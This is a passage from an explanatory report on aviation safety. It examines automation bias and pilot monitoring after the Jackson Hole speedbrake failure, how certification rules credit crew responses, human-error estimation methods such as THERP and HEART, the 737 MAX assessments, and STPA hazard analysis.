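In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges, and some also had a very good but imperfect automatic aid that told them when to respond to events. On events that the aid failed to mention but the gauges showed clearly, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the gauges.

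In an earlier experiment that is particularly relevant to false callouts, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire that no other indication supported. The pilots shut the engine down, and about two-thirds of them later remembered seeing at least one supporting indication that had not been there. If an expectation can create a false memory of an engine instrument, it could presumably do the same for a speedbrake lever, so investigators should treat a pilot's sincere recollection of having checked the lever with some caution.

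Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the displays showing what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check settings they had just made or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

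After touchdown, a pilot has a similar choice between attending to the aircraft, by looking at the runway and feeling the deceleration, and attending to the automation, by looking at the lever. The aircraft's behaviour is more natural to watch and usually more important, but deceleration does not show which device has failed.

Automation could also leave pilots free to think about things unrelated to the flight. *What Were They Thinking* (Werfelman, 2014) describes a study in which Stephen Casner of NASA and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler interrupted 18 airline pilots in a 747 simulator and asked what they were thinking about. With more automation, the pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the flight ahead, which is one of automation's intended benefits. But when everything was going to plan, about 21 percent of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared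 with 7 percent when things were going badly.

Mind-wandering probably doesn't explain why pilots miss an undeployed device on a short, snowy runway. The Jackson Hole pilots had prepared carefully, and the NTSB described them as alert. Casner and Schooler's result might apply better to an easy landing on a long runway, where a missed check does no harm but strengthens the habit of not checking properly.

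Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed much of this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Both affect experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome complacency. Most practice is with a system that works, so pilots have more reason to expect the speedbrakes to rise after every uneventful landing.

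### Why a second pilot may not help

An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. If each independently missed an undeployed speedbrake in one of every ten failures, both would miss it in only one of every hundred. But pilots on the same flight deck share expectations and can become absorbed in the same problem. They also listen to each other, so one false callout can reassure both.

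Berman's notes show how seldom crews corrected lapses in monitoring. "Caught" here means that somebody noticed the deviation and put it right:

| Deviation | Number observed | Number caught |
|---|---|---|
| Callout late or omitted | 211 | 12 |
| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 |
| Aircraft's state or position not monitored | 67 | 9 |
| Checklist response without looking | 43 | 7 |
| System set incorrectly | 62 | 32 |

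Pilots caught about half of the incorrectly set systems but only one of the 113 omitted verifications. A switch in the wrong position stays where someone can notice it, and it may trigger a light or change how the aircraft behaves, whereas an omitted check has no visible effect unless the item it should have covered is wrong.

On Berman's flights, when the first officer was flying and the captain monitoring, as at Jackson Hole, first officers responded to only 8.5 percent of the captain's deviations. When captains were flying, they responded to 6.2 percent of the first officer's. Dismukes and Berman think the two roles explain this, because the pilot flying is busy flying. Many of the deviations were also too trivial to mention, so pilots would presumably correct more of the serious ones.

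The first officer at Jackson Hole could correct the false reverser callout at once because he had the reverse levers in his hand. He was not touching the speedbrake lever, and the captain had just told him that it had moved.

Experiments by Skitka and Mosier, with students and later with professional pilots, found that two-person crews were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects teams. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked where both pilots looked at the same time in 17 Boeing 737 crews. The study raises the possibility that some of the monitoring investigators call inadequate occurs when both pilots watch the same instruments, so the crew may miss something even though each pilot is watching diligently.

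A pilot's role also strongly affects where they look. According to PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots*, a computer model could tell the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring with 97 percent accuracy from their eye movements alone. The most useful clues were how often and how long each person looked at the manual tracking task. When the captain at Jackson Hole took over the reverse levers, he added a task and probably also changed where he looked, so that for a while both pilots were looking at things as a pilot flying does and neither was looking as a monitor would.

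### Is "complacency" an explanation or a verdict?

Critics of the complacency research object that it can make reasonable behaviour look like a fault in hindsight. A sensible person checks things that change quickly or are likely to fail more often than things that are reliable, so sooner or later something reliable will fail while they are looking elsewhere.

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missed failures alone do not show that someone was complacent. If a warning light stays on for ten seconds, and the best way to divide attention among several displays is to glance at the light every 20 seconds, even a perfect operator will miss half the warnings. To show complacency, they argued, a researcher must first establish how often the operator should have looked and then show that the operator looked less often. On this view, the detection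 rates in the 1993 experiment do not prove complacency, because Parasuraman and colleagues did not establish the best possible strategy for their volunteers.

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue that complacency is a folk concept, which replaces one label with another without identifying a mechanism. An investigator might say that a pilot missed a failure because the pilot was complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed failure. The explanation is circular, and no evidence could prove it wrong.

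Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that researchers need a standard of adequate monitoring, and pointed to experiments that had one. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008), for example, had volunteers run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew in advance which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, and the computer recorded which ones the volunteers opened. The volunteers generally checked less than they needed to, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little. The researchers measured the checking separately from the mistake, which avoids the circular argument.

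Eye-tracking can provide a similar but limited measurement in a cockpit. According to *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, people can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and can know about something they have not looked at directly. An eye-tracker could have shown whether the Jackson Hole captain looked back at the speedbrake lever, but not what he believed when he called "deployed".

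This dispute is easier to settle for the landing roll because airlines' required callouts already set a minimum standard. By American's standard, the captain spoke too early, whether or not "complacent" is the right word. But the airline's procedures did not say how often a pilot should look again afterwards, and the critics' point is strongest there.

On average, a second glance at the speedbrakes saves almost no runway. At Jackson Hole, their failure to deploy added 2,300 feet (about 700 m) to the stopping distance. If speedbrakes failed to deploy on one landing in 100,000, and a second glance always saved that full distance, the average saving would be 7 mm per landing. It is therefore not unreasonable for a pilot to spend that half-second looking outside instead.

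The argument is weaker once the aircraft fails to slow as expected. A speedbrake failure is then much more likely than one in 100,000, so checking again is far more useful. Both Jackson Hole pilots had noticed the poor deceleration, but they already had an explanation for it because they knew the reversers were stuck. One fault can hide another in this way without anyone being careless, because the evidence that should arouse suspicion already seems to be explained.

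There is fairly good evidence of reliance at Jackson Hole in the sense that the captain expected the speedbrakes to rise and stopped checking too early. The evidence that he was generally lax is much weaker. The NTSB wrote only that his expectations might have made him less vigilant, which seems about right.

### From the laboratory to a 30-second landing roll

None of these experiments tested whether a crew would notice undeployed speedbrakes after touchdown. In the best-known result, complacency took about 20 minutes to appear, while a landing roll lasts about half a minute. If tired or drifting attention caused that complacency, the result would have little bearing on landing.

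The comparison between constant and changing automation suggests that people miss a failure mainly because they have learned to expect the automation to work. The volunteers learned this in 20 minutes, whereas an airline pilot has learned it over thousands of landings. Lee and Moray found that current trust depends on earlier trust, so the expectation plausibly carries over from one flight to the next, although they studied a simulated juice plant, not separate flights over many years.

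Real speedbrakes are also much more reliable than the automation in the laboratory. Even at its higher setting, the 1993 routine missed about one malfunction in eight, so volunteers encountered several failures in every session. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) ran a more realistic experiment in which the automation failed only once. Volunteers were less likely to notice the failure when they had other tasks to do, or if it came late in the session rather than early. In this respect the usual experiments may understate the problem, since pilots can go a whole career without seeing a particular failure.

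The laboratory studies may overstate the problem in other respects. Students at a personal computer have little to lose, while a pilot on a short runway is strongly motivated to stop. Pilots also have a procedure that directs them to the speedbrake lever at a particular moment, and a lever moving by itself is more conspicuous than a gauge drifting out of range. The studies are therefore good evidence about how people divide their attention, but their detection rates are of almost no use for estimating how many crews would catch a speedbrake failure.

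The research on interruptions and missed alarms needs less adjustment for differences in duration. In the study by Dehais and colleagues, pilots missed a sound during a brief emergency on approach, and the captain at Jackson Hole started taking over the reverse levers in less than a second. There is no reason to think that pilots must work for a long time before their attention becomes fixed on one problem.

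A full-flight simulator could test the two accounts directly. Researchers could compare landings on which only the automatic speedbrakes failed with landings on which the reversers failed too. If most crews noticed the speedbrake failure when the reversers worked but missed it when they did not, distraction would be the main problem. If many crews missed it even with working reversers, reliance on automation would matter more than the NTSB's formal finding suggests. Each crew could be surprised only once, because they would watch the speedbrake lever closely on every later landing. Researchers would need about 40 crews for each condition to distinguish reliably between, say, 80 percent of crews noticing the failure and 50 percent.

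## How do certification rules count on pilots to notice a failure?

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show regulators that dangerous failures will be rare enough. How rare a failure must be depends on its effects, which often depend on how the pilots respond. If the automatic speedbrakes fail, the landing roll is slightly longer when a pilot raises them by hand within two seconds, but the aircraft may run off the runway if nobody notices. The manufacturer has to decide which outcome to assume, usually before any airline pilot has flown the aircraft.

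The main US rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised it in August 2024, partly to bring it closer to CS-25, the European certification specifications for large aircraft. EASA had adopted similar criteria in 2020. An advisory circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives detailed guidance, but manufacturers may use another method if the FAA accepts it.

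Engineers usually work from two handbooks that the standards body SAE International published in December 2023. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft systems, and ARP4761A covers safety assessment. Stoll (2020) explains in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* that European law does not require manufacturers to follow SAE's handbooks or even CS-25, but following them makes it easier to show compliance with the binding regulations.

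### From a function to a fault tree

SAE has long taught the method using the wheel brakes of an imaginary twin-engined airliner, the S18. *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of this example that SAE published in 2011. The S18 carries 300 to 350 passengers and has eight braked wheels.

Engineers begin by listing what the aircraft has to do. The S18 has nine basic functions, including control on the ground, which includes slowing down. The wheel brakes provide the main stopping force.

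They then ask how each function could go wrong, without yet considering which part might break. This step, the functional hazard assessment, identifies failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people aboard. For example, the S18's brakes could all stop working, work on one side only, or come on by themselves during take-off.

Next, the engineers classify each failure condition by its severity, which determines how often it is allowed to happen. The lowest of the FAA's five classes, "no safety effect", has no target for frequency.

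| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the pilots | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Slightly more work | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin | Significantly more work | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin | Too overloaded to be relied on | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | about 1 in a billion |

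A catastrophic failure condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours. The FAA cautions that the figures are aids to judgement and are not its goals for accident rates.

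In SAE's example, the loss of all wheel braking on landing must be "extremely remote", the target for a hazardous condition. Since an aircraft lands once per flight, the FAA tells manufacturers to treat the hourly limit for such a failure as a limit per flight. Averaging the risk over a five-hour flight would allow five times as many failures.

Finally, the engineers have to show that the design meets the target. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure condition and works down to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. The engineers multiply the probabilities of two independent failures if both are needed to cause the condition, and add them if either is enough.

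Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal brake circuit and the backup circuit each fail independently on one landing in 10,000. Both then fail on one landing in 100 million, which is within the target. But if the two circuits share a valve that fails on one landing in a million, failures of that valve alone would disable both circuits ten times as often as the target allows. Analysts therefore look for shared parts, and for events such as a burst tyre that could damage both circuits at once.

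SAE's designers started with a single hydraulic circuit and an accumulator, which stores pressure in reserve. After a preliminary assessment, they added a second circuit and a second brake computer. They later replaced the two computers with a single two-channel computer because it was cheaper and easier to maintain. Bozzano and colleagues rebuilt SAE's example in software that generates fault trees automatically, and found that one design flaw affected more versions than SAE had reported. Their model leaves out the autobrake and represents the pilots only as a force on the brake pedals. It is good for finding weaknesses in the brake system, but it cannot represent a pilot who has not noticed that anything is wrong.

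### What changes when the crew know

Hazard tables often list the same failure twice, once with a warning to the crew and once without. In the original ARP4761, from 1996, SAE classed an unannounced loss of the ability to slow down on landing as catastrophic, because the aircraft would overrun the runway at high speed. It classed the same loss as only hazardous if the crew knew beforehand, because they could choose a more suitable airport, alert the emergency services and prepare the passengers. Under the FAA's figures, the unannounced failure has to be a hundred times rarer than the announced one.

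In *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026) assessed a system that warns pilots when the wings are about to lose lift. They classed a malfunction of the sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow as hazardous, but an incorrect reading from it as catastrophic if the crew is not alerted.

The reasoning works less well for the landing roll. A brake warning during the cruise might give the crew an hour to prepare. But they find out that the automatic speedbrakes have failed only after touchdown, when they can no longer choose another runway unless they go around. How much it helps to notice the failure at that point depends almost entirely on how quickly they act.

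A recent agreement between the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, who work together on certification as a group called CATA, helps estimate how much those seconds matter. CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024) treats a failure that sends an aircraft off the runway at more than 60 knots as catastrophic. Between 30 and 60 knots it is at least hazardous, and at 30 knots or less it is at least major. The overruns at Little Rock (97 knots) and Warsaw (72 knots) would be classed as catastrophic and the 2005 overrun at Midway (53 knots) as at least hazardous. The 2011 overrun at Midway (about 30 knots) would fall near the boundary between hazardous and major.

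Consider again an aircraft that touches down at 140 knots, needs 860 m to stop at 3 m/s² and has 210 m to spare. Suppose that it slows at only 2 m/s² until a pilot notices that the speedbrakes are down and raises them:

| Speedbrakes raised by hand | Speed at the end of the runway | Minimum class |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 seconds | Stops just in time | No excursion |
| After 12 seconds | about 28 knots | Major |
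| After 15 seconds | about 42 knots | Hazardous |
| Never | about 58 knots | Hazardous |

If pilots are inattentive between 12 and 15 seconds after touchdown, the target becomes a hundred times stricter. CATA warns manufacturers against relying on speeds close to a boundary, so a cautious manufacturer would probably treat the last case as catastrophic. Another could assume that pilots always respond within 10 seconds and conclude that the same fault never causes an excursion.

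CATA's standard assumptions are fairly lenient. The baseline is a dry runway after a well-flown approach, and manufacturers need not consider buildings or vehicles beyond the runway. The regulators were still discussing how to treat wet and contaminated surfaces. At Midway in 2005, the runway was covered in snow and there was a road just outside the fence, so an assessment based on these assumptions would have left out much of what made the overrun deadly. The assumptions have a practical basis, because a manufacturer cannot analyse every airport in the world. CATA is stricter about help for the crew, and does not let manufacturers count on cockpit alerts that warn of an overrun.

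### How pilots earn credit

A manufacturer takes crew credit when it assumes in a safety assessment that pilots will notice a failure and respond correctly in time. The FAA allows this if the response needs no exceptional skill or strength and does not interfere with other safety tasks. The manufacturer must check that the aircraft indicates the failure and that pilots will recognise the indication. It must also show that pilots can reasonably be expected to act correctly and quickly enough.

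Pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists review these points, and complicated cases may need simulator or flight tests. If the reviewers find the indication recognisable and the workload acceptable, analysts can treat the pilots' action as "satisfactorily accomplished". Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

The reviewers thus either accept or reject the assumption that pilots will respond correctly. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. The safety calculation therefore includes a component's failure rate, such as once in a million hours, but in effect treats pilots as perfect once the reviewers have accepted their response. This has some justification, because a made-up error rate could make a poor design look safe. But it makes the judgement about the pilots extremely important, especially when a single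 failure would be catastrophic without their help.

The FAA also distinguishes errors from failures. A slipping clutch is a failure, while a pilot calling "deployed" too early is an error. The error can make the failure's effects worse, but it does not count as a second failure. An analyst assessing whether a single failure could destroy the aircraft must therefore judge what the crew will do.

The FAA's guidance limits how much a manufacturer can rely on pilots. Crew action should not replace proper system design, and manufacturers should consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. If the result would be severe, the aircraft must give the crew timely information. This can come from a light, a sound or the aircraft's own behaviour, such as the shaking before a stall.

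An aircraft's behaviour is a weak cue to a speedbrake failure, because poor deceleration feels much the same whatever the cause. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that pilots would notice the aircraft was not slowing enough, but would find it much harder to argue that they would know which lever to pull. The FAA requires any alert to be obvious and unambiguous, and to come while the crew still have time to prevent the worst outcome.

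The loose pin in the Jackson Hole aircraft was a latent failure, one that nothing detects or announces when it occurs. The FAA's new rule puts stricter limits on latent failures that could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. The accompanying guidance treats regular checks by pilots or mechanics as a poor substitute for automatic monitoring where that is practical.

The wheel brakes are partly exempt from these requirements. Under another rule, no single brake failure may more than double the braked stopping distance, and the FAA considers that safe enough without an analysis of the circumstances. The exemption doesn't apply if the failure also affects something else. The FAA's example is a broken hydraulic line that disables both a brake and the speedbrakes. CATA adds that manufacturers still have to consider runway excursions for the aircraft as a whole.

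### A separate rule on pilots' mistakes

Section 25.1309 mainly covers equipment failures. Section 25.1302 covers whether pilots can use the equipment properly. The FAA introduced it in 2013, after EASA had adopted a similar rule. Pilots must have the controls and information they need, in a clear form. Automatic systems must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the design must also help pilots manage the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make in service. The rule assumes that pilots are trained and acting in good faith, and it does not cover reckless acts or lapses in hand-flying skill.

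The aviation blog Jetwhine quotes FAA guidance that aims to reduce errors that result from design and to let crews "detect and manage errors that do occur". The second aim is more relevant to a false callout. An engineer applying section 25.1309 would ask how often a speedbrake lever fails to complete its travel, as happened at Jackson Hole, while an engineer applying section 25.1302 would ask how a pilot who had already called "deployed" was supposed to discover the failure.

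Evaluators watch pilots use the equipment and judge, without a numerical target, whether the pilots' mistakes are easy enough to notice and correct. This method suits the problem better than a fault tree, but the result depends heavily on which situations the evaluators choose to test. For example, a pilot assessing a speedbrake warning in a simulator is expecting it, and so will probably notice it.

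### Can analysts put a number on a missed failure?

Other industries do calculate the probability of human error. The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for US nuclear regulators. An analyst divides a job into small steps, looks up a basic error rate for each and adjusts it for conditions such as stress.

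THERP also deals with errors that are not independent. If one person has already made a mistake, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, for the person who should catch it. Where *N* is the second person's normal error rate, high dependence raises it to

(1 + *N*) / 2

Suppose the pilot monitoring and the pilot flying each normally miss an undeployed speedbrake once in 100 failures. If their misses are independent, both pilots miss it once in 10,000 failures. If the analyst assumes high dependence, the pilot flying misses 50.5 percent of the failures that the pilot monitoring has missed, so both miss it about once in 200. The analyst's opinion of how much the pilots influence each other can therefore change the result by a factor of about 50.

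A later method, HEART, is quicker to use. Jeremy Williams introduced this Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique in the 1980s. The analyst picks one of several general kinds of task, each with a standard error rate, and multiplies it for every condition that makes errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect, and the analyst judges what proportion of it applies:

multiplier = (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

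A quick, routine, well-practised task has a standard error rate of 2 percent. Shortage of time can multiply that rate by up to 11, and an unfamiliar situation by up to 17. An analyst could assume that a tenth or three-tenths of each effect applies to a speedbrake failure, and neither choice would be obviously wrong. A tenth gives multipliers of 2 and 2.6 and an error rate of about 10 percent, while three-tenths gives an error rate of 46 percent.

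Critics have long objected to this dependence on judgement. Erik Hollnagel argued that the circumstances of a task matter more than any standard error rate for it. An international study compared analysts' predictions with the performance of reactor crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway, and found that different teams and methods could produce very different predictions for the same event. The methods were developed for nuclear control rooms, where people usually have longer to think. THERP's standard curve assumes that operators will not diagnose a fault within the first minute, by which time a landing aircraft has stopped or left the runway.

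The FAA therefore has good reasons not to accept such figures as proof that a design is safe. The figures can still be useful for comparing designs or finding which assumption matters most. For two pilots watching the same lever, the calculation suggests that each pilot's basic error rate matters less than whether one pilot's mistake leads to the other's.

### When the failure is also the distraction

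Whether pilots notice a failure can also depend on the machine. In another invented example, automatic speedbrakes fail to deploy on one landing in 10,000, and pilots miss the failure one time in 100. Multiplying the two gives one missed failure in a million landings. If the analyst has classed a missed failure as major, the target is one in 100,000, and this rate is ten times better.

If whatever disables the speedbrakes also distracts the pilots, and they then miss the failure 30 percent of the time, there would be 30 missed failures per million landings. That is 30 times the first analyst's estimate and three times the target. The FAA allows some leeway for uncertain data, but only up to about twice the limit for a major condition. The parts are as reliable as before, but the first estimate was too low because it used a miss rate from calm landings, when pilots have fewer distractions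 than they would during this failure.

The link need not be present every time to do damage. If only one speedbrake failure in ten comes with a distraction, the average miss rate is

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.039

or nearly four times the calm rate. About three-quarters of the missed failures then happen in the distracted tenth. Testing pilots with a speedbrake failure and nothing else would show that they catch 99 percent of them, and would give no hint of where most of the danger lay. At Jackson Hole, the crew missed the speedbrakes while struggling with reversers that had locked moments after touchdown.

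Analysts already understand this problem in machinery. Stoll describes independence between random failures as a basic assumption of the traditional method, and the FAA expects manufacturers to test that assumption. The FAA's list of possible common causes includes crew errors and faulty sensors that feed several systems. It also warns that a failure and bad weather may each make the other more likely. But it has no comparable procedure for a failure that changes how well the pilots monitor, because it doesn't assign a probability to their monitoring.

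Some researchers think the method needs more than better estimates. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) consider the ARP4761 process of limited effectiveness for complex modern aircraft. In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, they compare it with STPA, a different hazard analysis.

### The 737 MAX and the rules since

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major hazard. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and promptly counter it with the ordinary controls.

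Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by reproducing the nose-down movement, but not the sensor fault that might cause it. In the accidents, the same faulty sensor also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Having to make sense of these warnings while the nose kept dropping made it harder for the pilots to respond to the failure.

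In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most immediate was to have Boeing reconsider any assessment of the MAX that assumed pilots would respond promptly and correctly, taking into account every alert the crew might face at the same time. The board wanted the same review for other US-certified airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and standards for cockpit systems that would help crews work out which of several alerts mattered most.

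These recommendations concern flight controls, but they apply equally to the landing roll. A test that fails only the speedbrakes would show whether pilots can notice the lever. To learn whether they would notice it in service, the manufacturer would also have to reproduce the fault's other effects, such as reversers that stick because of the same air/ground signal.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA cites the act as the reason its 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on clearly documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The guidance also tells manufacturers to consider how complex the crew's task is, what training the crew has had, and whether the number of failures might affect the crew's performance. These improvements address part of what went wrong with the MAX.

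The certification rules do not provide a method for checking assumptions about pilots. The FAA does not specify how many pilots a manufacturer should test, how surprised they should be or what share of them must respond in time. The FAA's revised rule lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, made between 1999 and 2014, but none of the seven from 2019. In one of the four, from 2014, the NTSB asked for manufacturers to justify the assumptions in their safety assessments, but that recommendation concerns new technology in general.

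GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft makers, also reviewed the human-factors proposals that followed the accidents and made 15 recommendations. Its topics included pilots' response times, the choice of representative pilots for tests and the analysis of human error. In January 2024 the FAA proposed another rule, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), which would require manufacturers to give the agency safety-critical information during certification and keep it up to date afterwards.

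The safety-assessment rule that took effect on 26 September 2024 applies to manufacturers seeking certification. It does not require Boeing to reassess what happens when a pilot misses the speedbrake lever on the 757s and older 737s already in service.

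## What does a hazard analysis find when it treats the pilots as part of the system?

Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) look for reasons why a trained pilot, doing what seems sensible at the time, might leave the speedbrakes down. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, developed the method and treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when nothing breaks. In a conventional safety assessment, by contrast, reviewers decide whether pilots will respond properly to a failure, and analysts then leave pilot error out of the calculation.

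Traditional methods divide an aircraft into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. According to the STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this works if the parts are independent and behave the same way together as they do alone. Many mechanical parts nearly meet those conditions, but the pilots at Jackson Hole did not, because how well they watched the speedbrakes depended on what the reversers were doing.

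Software often doesn't meet the conditions either. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020), written for the FAA, surveyed accidents in which a problem in one system spread to others. The components that received bad data typically responded as their designers had specified.

### Four steps

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) divides STPA into four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a wrecked aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the landing roll, the main hazard is that the aircraft slows too little to stop on the remaining runway.

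The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and the commands and feedback that pass between them. On the 757, both the pilots and an automatic actuator can move the speedbrake lever. The pilots' feedback includes the position of the lever, the feel of the deceleration and each other's callouts. The diagram can also include the airline, which influences the pilots through training and procedures.

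In the third step, analysts check each command for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because a controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or holds it too long or too briefly. Analysts always state the context, because pulling the speedbrake lever is right on the runway but dangerous in the air.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a correct command might have no effect. From these they derive requirements for the design, procedures and training, but they do not calculate a probability.

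### What a pilot or computer takes to be true

Much of the fourth step concerns the controller's process model, which is what a pilot believes, or a computer has registered, about the aircraft. If the model is wrong, the controller can take an action that would be right if the model were accurate but is wrong for the aircraft's actual state.

Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. When the legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals, so the software registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 m above the surface. On the A320 at Warsaw, by contrast, the computers did not register a landing that had already begun.

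In their account of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012, both the computer and the pilots had wrong process models. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected them to open as they always had, and quickly applied high engine power, which would have helped stop the aircraft sooner if the reversers had opened. Instead, the engines pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

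Wrong beliefs often come from poor feedback. At the University of Graz in Austria, the brake pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this, so pilots pressed longer and harder than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas thought the best solution was to correct the software, although stronger pedals would also have stopped the breakages.

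STPA's original model of a controller was not specific to people, so Thomas and Megan France, then a graduate student at MIT, developed an extension called "Engineering for Humans". *Engineering for Humans* (Thomas, France and colleagues, 2016) sets out its steps. Once analysts have found an unsafe control action, they list what the person needs to know and how the person could be wrong about each item. They then look for reasons the person's beliefs might not have kept up with events, and consider why someone might choose the unsafe action anyway.

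In this scheme, distraction and reliance on automation are mostly reasons why pilots do not update their beliefs. A distracted pilot does not take in new information about the speedbrakes, and one who relies on the automation may not look for it. France and Thomas (2017), in a paper also titled *Engineering for Humans*, applied the extension to Air France flight 447, which stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. They wanted to explain why unsafe actions can seem appropriate to pilots at the time.

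France showed in her thesis, *Engineering for humans*, that analysts can also use the extension to compare designs. In an earlier study for General Motors, she and Thomas examined four versions of an automated parking system. According to MIT's summary, the highly automated versions had 50 percent more unsafe control actions to prevent than the others. Automation made some of the driver's mistakes less harmful, but it also introduced new driver mistakes and mistakes that the computer could make. A higher count does not necessarily mean a more dangerous car, because rare and common mistakes are counted equally.

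### A second look at the wheel brakes

The most direct comparison with the certification method is *A Comparison of STPA and the ARP 4761 Safety Assessment Process* (2014). Leveson, Wilkinson and colleagues applied STPA to the wheel brakes of the imaginary airliner in SAE's handbook, ARP4761. They concluded that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations.

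It is easy to see how this could happen. For brakes of this kind, an analyst using STPA might list unsafe control actions such as these:

| Type | Autobrake controller | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not brake after touchdown, although armed | Do not press the pedals when the autobrake is not working |
| Given when unsafe | Brakes during a normal take-off | Press the pedals before touchdown |
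| Mistimed | Starts braking too late | Take over from a failed autobrake too late |
| Wrong duration | Stops braking while the aircraft is still fast | Release the pedals while the aircraft is still fast |

A fault tree can cover most of the autobrake column, as long as a broken part causes the failure. The first entry in the pilots' column is harder to cover because it depends on whether the pilots know that the autobrake has stopped working. They may have armed it themselves and missed a later change in its status. At a low setting, a working autobrake may apply no brake pressure while the reversers are slowing the aircraft, so one that has stopped working feels the same until the pilot reduces reverse thrust. By then, the aircraft has used much of the runway.

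Pilots can also lose braking when no equipment has failed. On an Embraer jet, a pilot who thinks the pedals add to the automatic braking might press them just hard enough to disengage the autobrake, leaving the aircraft with less braking than before.

Unlike STPA, the standard process can show whether a total loss of braking would be rare enough. STPA could show that the imaginary designers in SAE's example needed another way to stop the aircraft, but not whether two circuits would fail together once in a million landings or once in a billion.

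The comparison drew criticism on a mailing list for safety engineers soon after it appeared. Matthew Squair pointed out that Leveson and her colleagues had compared STPA with a worked example from a handbook. A textbook example leaves out much that a manufacturer's full assessment would include, so some of the omissions may be due more to the example than to the method. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Peter Ladkin (2014) replied that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but he was wary of generalising from it. He agreed that engineers had to do better than the traditional methods.

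### Following one unsafe action through

The speedbrakes show how the whole method works. Consider an airliner whose speedbrake lever works like the 757's. The loss to prevent is death, injury or damage in an overrun, and the hazard is insufficient deceleration. The command is the pilots' pull on the lever, which can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Crew do not extend the speedbrakes by hand when automatic deployment has not occurred |
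| Given when unsafe | Crew extend them while the aircraft is airborne after a bounce |
| Mistimed | Crew extend them too late to stop on the remaining runway |
| Wrong duration | Crew stow them while the aircraft still needs them to stop |

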